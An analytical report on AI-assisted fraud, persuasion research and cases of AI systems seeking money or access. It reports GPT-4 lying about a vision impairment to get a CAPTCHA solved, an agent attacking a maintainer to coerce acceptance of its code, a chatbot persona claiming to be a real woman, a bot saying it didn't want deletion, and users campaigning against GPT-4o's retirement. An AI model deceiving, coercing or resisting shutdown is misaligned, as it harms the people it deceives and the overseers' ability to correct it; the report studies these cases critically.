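These reports miss a lot. A developer sees only the accounts it catches, and can't see how much money the victims lost. Criminals can also run models on their own computers, which no developer monitors. Anthropic says it picked its cases because they were notable, not typical. It tries to judge "uplift", its term for the harm done with AI beyond what would have happened without it. That is the right thing to measure, but nobody has measured it for romance scams, whose operators had scripts and translators long before chatbots.

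### The video call in Hong Kong

In January 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's UK finance chief and asked for secret transactions. The employee suspected phishing, but became less suspicious after a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fabricated. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth about $25 million in total, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

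Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public footage, and that the figures on screen mostly gave instructions without holding a real conversation. The employee was already used to acting on a finance chief's orders, so no chatbot had to argue for the transfers. AI supplied false proof of who was giving the orders, which takes far less skill than changing someone's mind. One call to head office on a known number before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud.

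*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists two earlier frauds that worked in a similar way. In 2019 the British subsidiary of a German energy company lost $243,000 after a call in what sounded like the voice of the parent company's chief executive. In 2020 a cloned voice and forged emails led a bank manager to authorise transfers of $35 million.

The Hong Kong theft from Arup is a poor guide to how often this kind of fraud works, though people often cite it as a sign of what is coming. Arup lost more than three times as much as UK Finance recorded for all CEO fraud in 2025. Convincing fakes have become much easier to make since the call, yet British losses to this type of fraud have fallen. American businesses filed only 135 complaints of AI-related email compromise in 2025. Firms may have tightened their checks after hearing about Arup, or some may not report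 their losses.

### A dating agency for Indonesian men

In a 2026 case, scammers came closer to having a chatbot talk to victims for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write the agency's advertisements, then pressured men who showed interest to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a large payment. OpenAI estimated that the agency probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, according to *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026).

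The scammers typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot, a mixture that OpenAI considered unusual. This looks like a step towards using AI for the whole friendship stage, which none of the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed up to 2025 had described. It isn't clear how many of the victims the chatbot persuaded on its own. The number of victims is an estimate by a company that couldn't see the payments.

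OpenAI also found accounts impersonating lawyers and American law enforcement to approach people who had already been victims of fraud. Report Fraud describes the usual form of this scam, in which the criminal offers to recover the lost money, charges a fee in advance and disappears. The criminal does not need to be exceptionally eloquent, because he starts with a list of people who have paid a fraudster before and badly want their money back. A persuasive AI could choose its targets in the same way.

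### Chatbots that misled their own users

A chatbot can mislead someone without a criminal operating it. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta, on Facebook. It flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, gave him an address in New York and invited him to visit. His family tried to stop him, but he set out anyway, fell in a car park on the way and died of his injuries three days later.

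The messages survive, so there is little doubt about what the chatbot wrote. The man travelled because of its invitation, but he died from a fall, and an able-bodied man might have just come home disappointed. It is also doubtful that the chatbot deceived him, because deception has to be deliberate. A model playing a flirtatious character tends to produce what such a character would write, including claims to be real. The chatbot didn't ask him for money and had no evident use for his visit.

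The case shows that a chatbot can influence a man more than his family's pleas do. He was unusually vulnerable, and one death among a vast number of users doesn't show how often this happens.

Other people have spent money after long conversations with a chatbot. CNN reported in 2025 on a man in New York State who became convinced that ChatGPT was conscious. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer system for his basement, hoping to move the chatbot there and set it free. ChatGPT advised him on what to buy. In 2026 the Guardian described an IT consultant in Amsterdam who put about €100,000 into a start-up based on a delusion he developed while using ChatGPT.

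Both stories rely heavily on what the men remembered afterwards, and neither can show what would have happened without the chatbot. People sometimes spend their savings on hopeless projects during a mental illness, and someone who is becoming ill may also spend more time talking to a chatbot. An agreeable listener, available all night, probably made matters worse, but individual cases can't show by how much.

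The man who bought a basement computer on ChatGPT's behalf did something very like what people worry about, but ChatGPT couldn't have moved onto it because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. The idea seems to have grown out of weeks of conversation in which he and the chatbot built on each other's messages. The case is much better evidence that a person can come to want to help a chatbot than that the chatbot was trying to get help.

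### Why the record supports neither side very well

Huge numbers of people have used chatbots for years, but chatbots have initiated hardly any known frauds on their own. A sceptic might conclude that the fear is misplaced.

Gaps in the reporting weaken this conclusion a little. The FBI's AI label doesn't record who decided to commit the crime, so a theft that an AI system started on its own could appear in the figures as an ordinary romance scam. There are probably few such cases, though, because stolen money has to go somewhere, and investigators would have noticed if they kept finding accounts with no criminal behind them.

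A better explanation for the low number is that developers train models to refuse to help with fraud. The lack of thefts may mean that this training works reasonably well. That would be good news about present systems, but it wouldn't show that they would behave the same way without the training, or that the training would still work in a system far more capable than people.

Most chatbots have also had very little opportunity to steal. For much of their history they could only reply when a user typed something, and couldn't telephone a stranger, open a bank account or follow a plan for six weeks. Even someone convinced that a superintelligence would steal would therefore have expected almost no thefts by these chatbots.

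The small number of thefts so far is only weak evidence that advanced systems won't eventually steal in this way. Suppose the chance of seeing so few by now is 95% if they eventually will and 99% if they won't. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that they won't at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. The numbers are invented, but any two chances this high and this close together would give a similar result. As AI agents gain accounts of their own and work for longer without supervision, the gap between the two chances should widen, and a continued lack of thefts would become much more reassuring.

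The $893 million doesn't confirm the fear either, because human criminals chose to steal that money and the total doesn't measure how much AI helped them. Suppose a gang steals $10 million a year using human translators, and $11 million after switching to ChatGPT. All $11 million would count as AI-related, though AI added only $1 million. Once every gang routinely uses chatbots, AI-related losses will equal all losses, even if criminals steal no more than before. Finding the unreported cases would make the total larger but wouldn't show how much of it AI caused.

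Scam figures suggest there may be limits to what scammers gain by making more attempts. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks and contributed a foreword to UK Finance's report, recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Confirmed cases in which a deceived customer sent money rose by only 7% across UK Finance's members. The two figures cover different groups of banks, and BioCatch has a commercial interest, but if AI is making scams much easier to attempt, most of the additional attempts seem to be failing.

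Refusals, by contrast, may keep losses below what the models could achieve. Criminals have to disguise their requests or settle for a model that will cooperate, which may not be the best one. In the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, it found no scammers using its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. Losses from fraud carried out with weaker models can't show how effective stronger ones would be at it.

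The losses are even harder to apply to an AI acting alone, because the models had limited autonomy and people supplied everything they lacked. British banks disrupted 12,438 "money mules" in 2025, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. An AI without a gang would have to recruit mules itself or pay someone who already had them. Both are possible, since human gangs do this routinely, but each new helper might keep the money or go to the police.

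## AI systems that received or sought money and access

Human criminals commit nearly all recorded fraud, but in a few other well-known cases an AI system itself asked for money or access, or people acted on its behalf without being asked.

| Case | What the AI asked for | What it got | Who controlled that afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 safety test, 2023 | The answer to a puzzle that blocks bots | The answer | The testers |
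| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Money for computing and upkeep | $50,000 in bitcoin, then gifts of cryptocurrency | The artist who built it |
| AI Village, 2025 and 2026 | Donations to charity | $1,984, then at least $505 | The charities |
| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | Six more months in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Acceptance of its code | Apparently nothing | Nobody |

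### Truth Terminal

In early 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, left copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other. Some of the conversations developed a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, Ayrey then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on about 500 of the strangest conversations and a paper on AI-invented religions that he had drafted with Claude's help. He called the result Truth Terminal and connected it to an account on X, where it began posting in June.

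In July Ayrey posted a picture of the bot's plans for spending $5 million, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen noticed it. In the public exchange that followed, the bot asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. It also announced plans to launch a cryptocurrency. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* adds that the bot proposed to "pay some humans to help me out". Andreessen called the terms acceptable, asked for a bitcoin address and sent $50,000.

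Andreessen knew he was talking to a bot. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that he also knew the money was going to Ayrey, and that both men were playing along with a good story. That is probably right, but it doesn't rule out persuasion, since a donor who knows a person will receive the money may still give it because the bot is funny.

The Information reports that Andreessen began following the bot when it had only a few dozen followers, then joked with it and flattered it, so the bot did not pick him out as a rich target. The gift was also small by his standards. For someone with a billion dollars, giving $50,000 is like someone with $100,000 giving $5.

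The bitcoin went to a wallet that Ayrey controlled, and he also had a good deal of control over the bot's posts. In his interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing among branches of the model's text and steering towards the more novel ones. Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast summary, *Truth Terminal* (2024), calls the bot autonomous and says it produced its posts independently. Ayrey is the better authority on how his bot worked, but it isn't clear how much he shaped its messages to Andreessen.

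#### The memecoin

Three months later the bot became associated with much larger sums. On 10 October 2024 it posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, someone on X linked it to a new memecoin of that name, GOAT, which an anonymous developer had created. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose appeal rests on a joke. Early the next morning Ayrey publicly asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and twelve minutes later it said yes. The Information reported that the bot promoted GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey, which is hard to reconcile with this sequence.

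Within ten days GOAT had a total value of over $500 million, and it later passed $1 billion. These totals are the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. If someone created 100 million coins and sold one to a friend for a dollar, this measure would value the currency at $100 million, though nobody would pay close to that for the rest.

The bot's own share was far smaller. Ettinger, writing in the Daily Dot, put its wallet at nearly half a million dollars, which had come from memecoin traders. Agnew gives a later figure of over a million. Many of these traders probably hoped that the bot would promote their coins, so their gifts were partly payment for advertising. The price of one coin rose 30% within hours of a brief endorsement by the bot.

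Ayrey said he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin privately, on condition that the buyer held them "responsibly".

#### What writers on AI have made of it

Widely shared posts at the time presented the story as the start of a disaster scenario in which an AI charms people into giving it resources. The LessWrong reconstruction calls it a "warning shot" and concludes that AI can manipulate markets. Pirate Wires' *The First AI Meme God* (2025) argues instead that locking AI down is a fantasy, because people will train strange systems whatever the large laboratories do.

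The phrase "manipulate markets" overstates what Truth Terminal did, because a person created the coin, Ayrey asked for the endorsement, and the buyers could see that it was a joke. The case better supports a more modest claim in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI could get outside help by "just asking". Truth Terminal asked openly for money, without pretending to be human, and a rich man paid. But the bot could produce little besides text, so it depended on Ayrey to hold and spend the money, and he could have switched it off at any time.

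Ayrey may be a more interesting example of persuasion than Andreessen. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness" to act on its behalf. It had also told him that it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. He knew why it wrote like this, since he had trained it on his own chats, and he warned in the same interview against believing that such systems have souls. Apparently, knowing this didn't make him fully immune to its persuasion. However, he held the bot's money and clearly stood to benefit if people thought it was persuasive.

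### GPT-4 and the hired worker

An older and even more famous case involves a lie. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without help. One task required it to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

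The worker asked the model, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI, reproduces OpenAI's description of the exchange.

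Early coverage often gave the impression that GPT-4 had arranged all this alone, although Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human* noted that some details were unclear. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay based on six pages of ARC's documentation, raises the question of how a program that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA had managed to pay somebody. ARC had supplied what GPT-4 needed to do so. ARC also found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at the larger task of copying themselves.

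However, the model came up with the excuse itself, and its written reasoning shows a plan to create a false belief. If that reasoning reflects how it arrived at its answer, this was deception in the strict sense. The lie may not have made a difference, though. The worker was being paid, had asked half-jokingly, and might have solved the puzzle even if the model had said it was a robot. The excuse mentioned 2captcha, a business that sells solved CAPTCHAs, and such businesses have many automated customers. Apart from the lie, the exchange was an ordinary purchase with the testers' money.

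### Agents that raised money for charity

AI Digest runs the AI Village, in which several AI agents each have a computer and work on a shared goal while the public watches online. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first project, in spring 2025. Four agents had 30 days, working about two hours a day, to raise money for a charity of their choice.

The agents chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and later added the Malaria Consortium. They set up fundraising pages and a Twitter account. Their appeal on the last day, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, listed $1,481 from 17 supporters for one charity and $503 from nine for the other. The total of $1,984 was about $76 per supporter and 28% of the agents' $7,000 target.

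The agents presented themselves as AI, and the money went to the charities, so donors risked very little by responding. Their reasons for giving are less clear. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* suggests some may have acted out of pity, and notes that the agents' post on a forum about effective charities finished with no upvotes. Others may have enjoyed watching and wanted the experiment to succeed. Neither motive would help an AI that wanted money for itself and had no audience.

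In spring 2026 a new group of agents tried to beat the record, this time raising money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists a 29-page website, two videos, a trivia game, a memory game about supply logistics and a poem that would unlock once donations reached $500. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), reported in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that 12 donors had given $320. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), later showed $505 towards a goal of $5,000.

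The 2026 agents used much more capable models, yet their average gift at that stage was about a third of the first group's. This is weak evidence about their persuasive ability. The organisers had forbidden them to contact strangers without human approval, and the tool for requesting approval broke on its first day, so the agents had to wait for people to visit their website. The idea of AI agents raising money was also a year old by then, and so less of a novelty. With so few donors, one large gift could also change the average a great deal.

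Another AI fundraiser had much more success. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that an AI avatar helped bring in $2 million across 50 institutions in less than a year, or $40,000 each on average. It contacted donors by text, email and video, and identified itself as AI. Colleges and universities, which were among the first to try it, keep long lists of former students and past donors. Some of these people would have given anyway, so the $2 million doesn't measure what the avatar added. But it does show that telling donors a fundraiser is AI doesn't necessarily put them off.

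### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which outside contributions to accept. In early 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. Shambaugh closed the submission, and Mossdorf's *WTF* reports that Shambaugh's explanation referred to the agent's own website.

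The agent then researched Shambaugh's background and published an article attacking his character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The article accused him of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had rejected the code because of who wrote it, not because of any flaw in it. In his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026), Shambaugh describes an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the changes.

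The agent sought a small piece of access, since code accepted into Matplotlib runs on a great many computers. Its method was closest to coercion, though it didn't fit the definition neatly because the agent attacked Shambaugh without first threatening to. It needed no special eloquence to make a refusal unpleasant, only a search engine and a blog. The attack doesn't seem to have worked on Shambaugh, but a less confident volunteer might have given in or stopped reviewing contributions.

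The main uncertainty is who decided to publish the article. Shambaugh says that the agent acted autonomously, but its owner was unknown, so outsiders couldn't check its instructions. The owner could have ordered the attack, or given the agent a combative personality and let it run. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and compares the episode with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where many of the supposedly remarkable posts clearly came from people.

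If nobody did either, this case is more worrying than Truth Terminal, even though no money was involved. The agent would have responded to a real person's refusal by pressuring him, which resembles the simulated blackmail in some laboratory tests. The agent's logs could probably show whether anyone did.

AI agents can also gain access without persuading or pressuring anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by technical means.

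### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People sometimes help an AI system without being asked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says that some users wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February.

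The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them were very upset. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". A petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to release the model publicly so that others could run it. It gathered over 22,000 signatures, according to Razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to build their own versions, and quotes a psychologist who attributes the difficulty of letting go partly to "feel-good hormones".

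This time OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says software developers could still use the model through the company's programming interface.

Nobody has shown that GPT-4o asked its users to campaign to keep it available. Customers also protest when a company discontinues a favourite drink, so the protest alone isn't evidence that the model persuaded them. But many of the campaign's supporters felt they were losing a companion, and the model's agreeable manner had helped to form that attachment. A system that tried to avoid being shut down would find some people willing to help before it asked them.

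The campaigners also wanted OpenAI to release GPT-4o for public download. This would have been much more valuable than $50,000, because anyone with the right computers could have copied the model and OpenAI could never have withdrawn it. OpenAI didn't release it. In August 2025, complaints from paying customers did keep the model in ChatGPT for six more months, but OpenAI could later reverse that decision.

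*We were asked to represent a sentient AI* (2026), by the British law firm Cripps, describes a May 2026 enquiry from someone who claimed to act for an AI system that had become sentient, and who wanted the firm to defend it against its creator. An AI has no legal standing to hire a lawyer, but a person who believes in it can try to hire one on its behalf. It isn't known whether the system suggested the idea or its user came up with it alone.

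### How much single cases can prove

Most of the people who gave something (Andreessen, the charity donors and GPT-4o's defenders) knew that an AI was involved, and only the TaskRabbit worker believed a lie about it. These cases are not good evidence that AI systems usually get help honestly, since they became famous partly because the AI was visible. If a system had posed as a human and collected money from someone who never found out, nobody would know to include it here.

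The sums people handed over directly were mostly small, and novelty probably explains some of them. Andreessen gave $50,000 to an unusual bot that amused him, and he would presumably have ignored imitators. The university fundraiser is better evidence of how people respond to repeated requests, but it worked on behalf of institutions they already supported.

The AI systems also needed human helpers. Ayrey held the wallet, ARC paid for the worker's time, and AI Digest gave its agents computers and decided whom they could contact. They needed this help partly because of the limits of AI systems at the time. An agent that already has a payment account would need less of it, though it would still depend on whoever could freeze the account.

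One clear example shows that someone would knowingly give money to an AI that asked for it, but not how often this happens. The rate depends on how many systems asked and got nothing, which nobody has counted. Truth Terminal's $50,000 would average $5,000 per bot if it was one of ten bots asking strangers for money in 2024 and the others received nothing, or 50 cents per bot if it was one of 100,000.

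## Estimating what a far more capable system could obtain

Every system described so far is much weaker than a superintelligence. One way to estimate what a superintelligence could obtain is to extend the trend in measured persuasion. Another is to look for a limit that no persuader could exceed. A third is to work out what an ordinary persuader could collect if each attempt cost almost nothing, because a system that runs in millions of copies may not need exceptional skill.

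### Bigger models and better training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models to find out whether bigger ones persuade better. The largest was trained with more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 percentage points (plausible range 1.1 to 2.1) to the effect on British adults' policy opinions. At that rate, doubling an effect of 10 points through size alone would take nearly two million times as much computing power.

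The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had finished with their own training methods. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, though both of those were probably much larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, presumably the same size as the March version, moved opinions by only 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the gain the researchers would expect from making the largest models of the time 100 times bigger.

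The difference between the two versions probably comes from post-training, the later stage in which a developer turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant. OpenAI may not have been aiming for persuasion. If it wasn't, a model can become considerably more persuasive as a side effect of training for something else, and nobody could predict the increase from the model's size.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models. Training models to imitate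 about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

Choosing among drafts in this way is a crude version of rehearsing on a model of the target, and the prospect of such rehearsal is one of the main reasons people expect a superintelligence to be very persuasive. The gains were modest, but the model that predicted people's reactions was a version of GPT-4o. A superintelligence would presumably predict them better, though nobody knows how much better, or how predictable people are.

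Information about the listener helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. That is evidence against the idea that a system could multiply its influence by finding the right appeal for each person. It is weaker evidence about fraud, where personal information mostly helps make a lie plausible. An assistant that knows which flour supplier Maya pays can write a believable false invoice without understanding her personality. In the large university phishing experiment, looking up the recipients more than doubled the AI's click rate.

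Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The average across everything they tested was 9.4 points.

#### Signs of flattening

AI's persuasiveness has improved quickly relative to that of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that early systems were no more persuasive than people on average and couldn't match professional debaters. By 2026, AI was beating world champions. But the size of AI's effect on opinions has stayed in a fairly narrow range. In the 2026 opinion experiments, its immediate effect was about 13 points, within the range found in the 2025 experiments. The questions and participants differed, so this doesn't prove that progress has stopped, but it suggests that AI is improving at persuasion on policy much more slowly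 than at mathematics or programming.

The 2025 paper gives some reasons to expect limits. Computing power may not keep growing as fast, there may be a psychological limit to how far people can be persuaded, and most people won't sit through a long, fact-filled argument unless someone pays them.

The flattening trend in how much larger models change people's opinions is also weak evidence about how much money they could obtain. In the petition experiments, the AI versions that changed opinions most did not reliably get the most signatures, and no comparable series of experiments has measured how well models of many sizes obtain payments or passwords.

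Some researchers have studied how a model's size affects its persuasiveness by having models persuade other models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models did better against a small Llama model, and their lead grew when they had three turns instead of one. The best, DeepSeek-R1, achieved an average gain of 1.27 on a seven-point scale over three turns, whereas average gains from a single turn never exceeded 0.23. But *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports that, within one older family of models, making the persuader nearly eight times larger did little to make it more persuasive, and the largest listener barely changed its answers whichever model argued with it. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) reports that larger models lost their overall advantage in groups that mixed large and small ones. None of these studies tested persuasion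 of people, but their results suggest that persuasive power doesn't depend on the persuader alone.

### Where developers draw the line

AI companies disagree about whether to set a level of persuasive ability at which a model needs special precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the critical level at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this definition exploratory and gives no numerical threshold.

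The framework recommends only fairly modest protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would unfold slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning suits propaganda better than fraud, since a victim can transfer their savings in minutes. The category also covers only misuse by people. Google deals separately with the possibility of a model pursuing its own aims.

Google tests each model on paid volunteers. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an experiment with 610 participants that again compared talking to a model with reading cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not detectably more effective. It did improve at hacking, solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 6.

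Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changing beliefs, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, so manipulation didn't improve noticeably between these models, although an experiment of this size could miss a moderate gain. If 20% of the people who read the cards had changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of those who talked to the model did. Google judged this substantial effect too small to trigger the closer examination that precedes the critical level. The results predate the more capable Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses separately.

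OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the severe risks it tracks in April 2025. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, had rated models for persuasion and reserved the top rating for one that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company said the framework now covered only risks that met a stricter definition, under which severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

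This was a decision about how to classify a risk, not a finding that models persuade poorly. It is defensible for a chatbot that changes a few votes, but less convincing for fraud, since one estimate already puts American losses from online fraud at $150 billion. Other developers kept the category. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons and hacking.

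### A limit for rational listeners

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how often a persuader can succeed with a perfectly rational listener. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 30% and will convict if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

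Without any investigation, the judge never convicts. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately flawed one, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor therefore wins 60 cases in 100, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

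No investigation could win more than 60. To see why, let p be the listener's initial belief that complying is right, t the belief they need before they comply, and q the chance that the persuader succeeds. Someone who expected the evidence to make them more confident, on average, should already be more confident. So a rational listener's final belief, averaged over everything the persuader might say, must equal p. Each success leaves the belief at t or higher, and each failure leaves it at zero or higher. Therefore:

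p ≥ q × t + (1 − q) × 0, which means q ≤ p / t

In the courtroom, 0.3 / 0.5 gives 0.6. If p is already as high as t, the listener complies without any persuasion.

Now suppose a stranger sends Maya an unexpected request. She thinks there is a 1% chance that agreeing would be right, and she would agree if she came to think the chance was at least 50%. The persuader can succeed at most 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%, of the time. Agreeing would be right in half of those cases. It is never right when the request comes from a fraudster, so a fraudster could succeed only about 1% of the time. The formula doesn't include the persuader's intelligence, so a superintelligence would face the same limit as a human.

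The more Maya could lose, the more confident she needs to be that a request is genuine. If she would lose L by agreeing to a false request and gain B by agreeing to a genuine one, she should agree when she thinks the probability that the request is genuine is at least L / (L + B).

| Request to Maya | Possible loss and gain | Initial belief | Belief needed | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
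| A stranger asks for a small gift | £5 and £20 | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| A stranger proposes a deal | £500 and £500 | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| A stranger offers an investment | £50,000 and £5,000 | 1% | 91% | 1.1% |
| Her usual assistant says an invoice is due | £500 and a £26 late fee avoided | 90% | 95% | 95% |

The figures are invented, and the gain from the gift is whatever Maya thinks helping a real cause is worth. But they show that a good reputation raises the limit far more than lower stakes do. The formula protects Maya from strangers but hardly at all from an assistant she has learned to trust.

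#### How real people differ

The limit assumes that the listener understands how the persuader chooses what to say, but people often don't. Fewer than a quarter of the readers in the ebook experiment noticed that the chatbot was favouring sponsored books, so most presumably took its praise at face value.

People may also count the same evidence many times. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 1% chance that a stranger's request is genuine, and the stranger then makes a claim that should multiply the odds by 1.2. Her estimate should rise to 1.2%. If the stranger makes 25 more claims that only restate the first, her estimate should stay there, but if she treats each one as new evidence, it will pass 50%. A persuader who can produce dozens of claims in one conversation might well benefit from this mistake.

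The starting belief can also be wrong. Someone who thinks 30% of investment offers are sound, when hardly any are, will fall for far more of them than the formula's limit for a well-informed person. A persuader can also influence something other than belief, as the late-night assistant did by wearing Maya down. Romance-baiting works partly by giving people affection they don't want to lose.

People also depart from the formula in ways that make them harder to persuade. Most people never read a stranger's message. Some reject true claims along with false ones, as Mercier emphasises. A receptionist who follows a rule never to read out a passcode has, in effect, a threshold above 100%, which no argument can reach. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also has to report honestly, which makes the reports worth listening to. A rational person facing somebody who can lie would give less weight to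 everything they heard, and the persuader would usually do worse than the formula's limit.

So the formula can't predict how many people would send money to a superintelligence. It does show that even great intelligence doesn't guarantee the ability to talk anyone into anything, because a careful person with good information could refuse 98% of the time. How close people can get to that standard depends more on habits and rules than on cleverness.

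### When asking costs almost nothing

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that an absurd first message about a Nigerian fortune saves scammers time by putting off all but the most credulous people. Sending a million emails is cheap, but corresponding with the people who reply takes hours, and the scammer loses money on anyone who asks questions for a week and then backs out.

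In the simplest version of Herley's model, an attempt is profitable when the share of targets who give, multiplied by the gain from each giver, exceeds the cost of an attempt. The table shows the share needed to break even.

| Cost of an attempt | Gain of $50 | Gain of $500 | Gain of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 cents | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
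| Half a cent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

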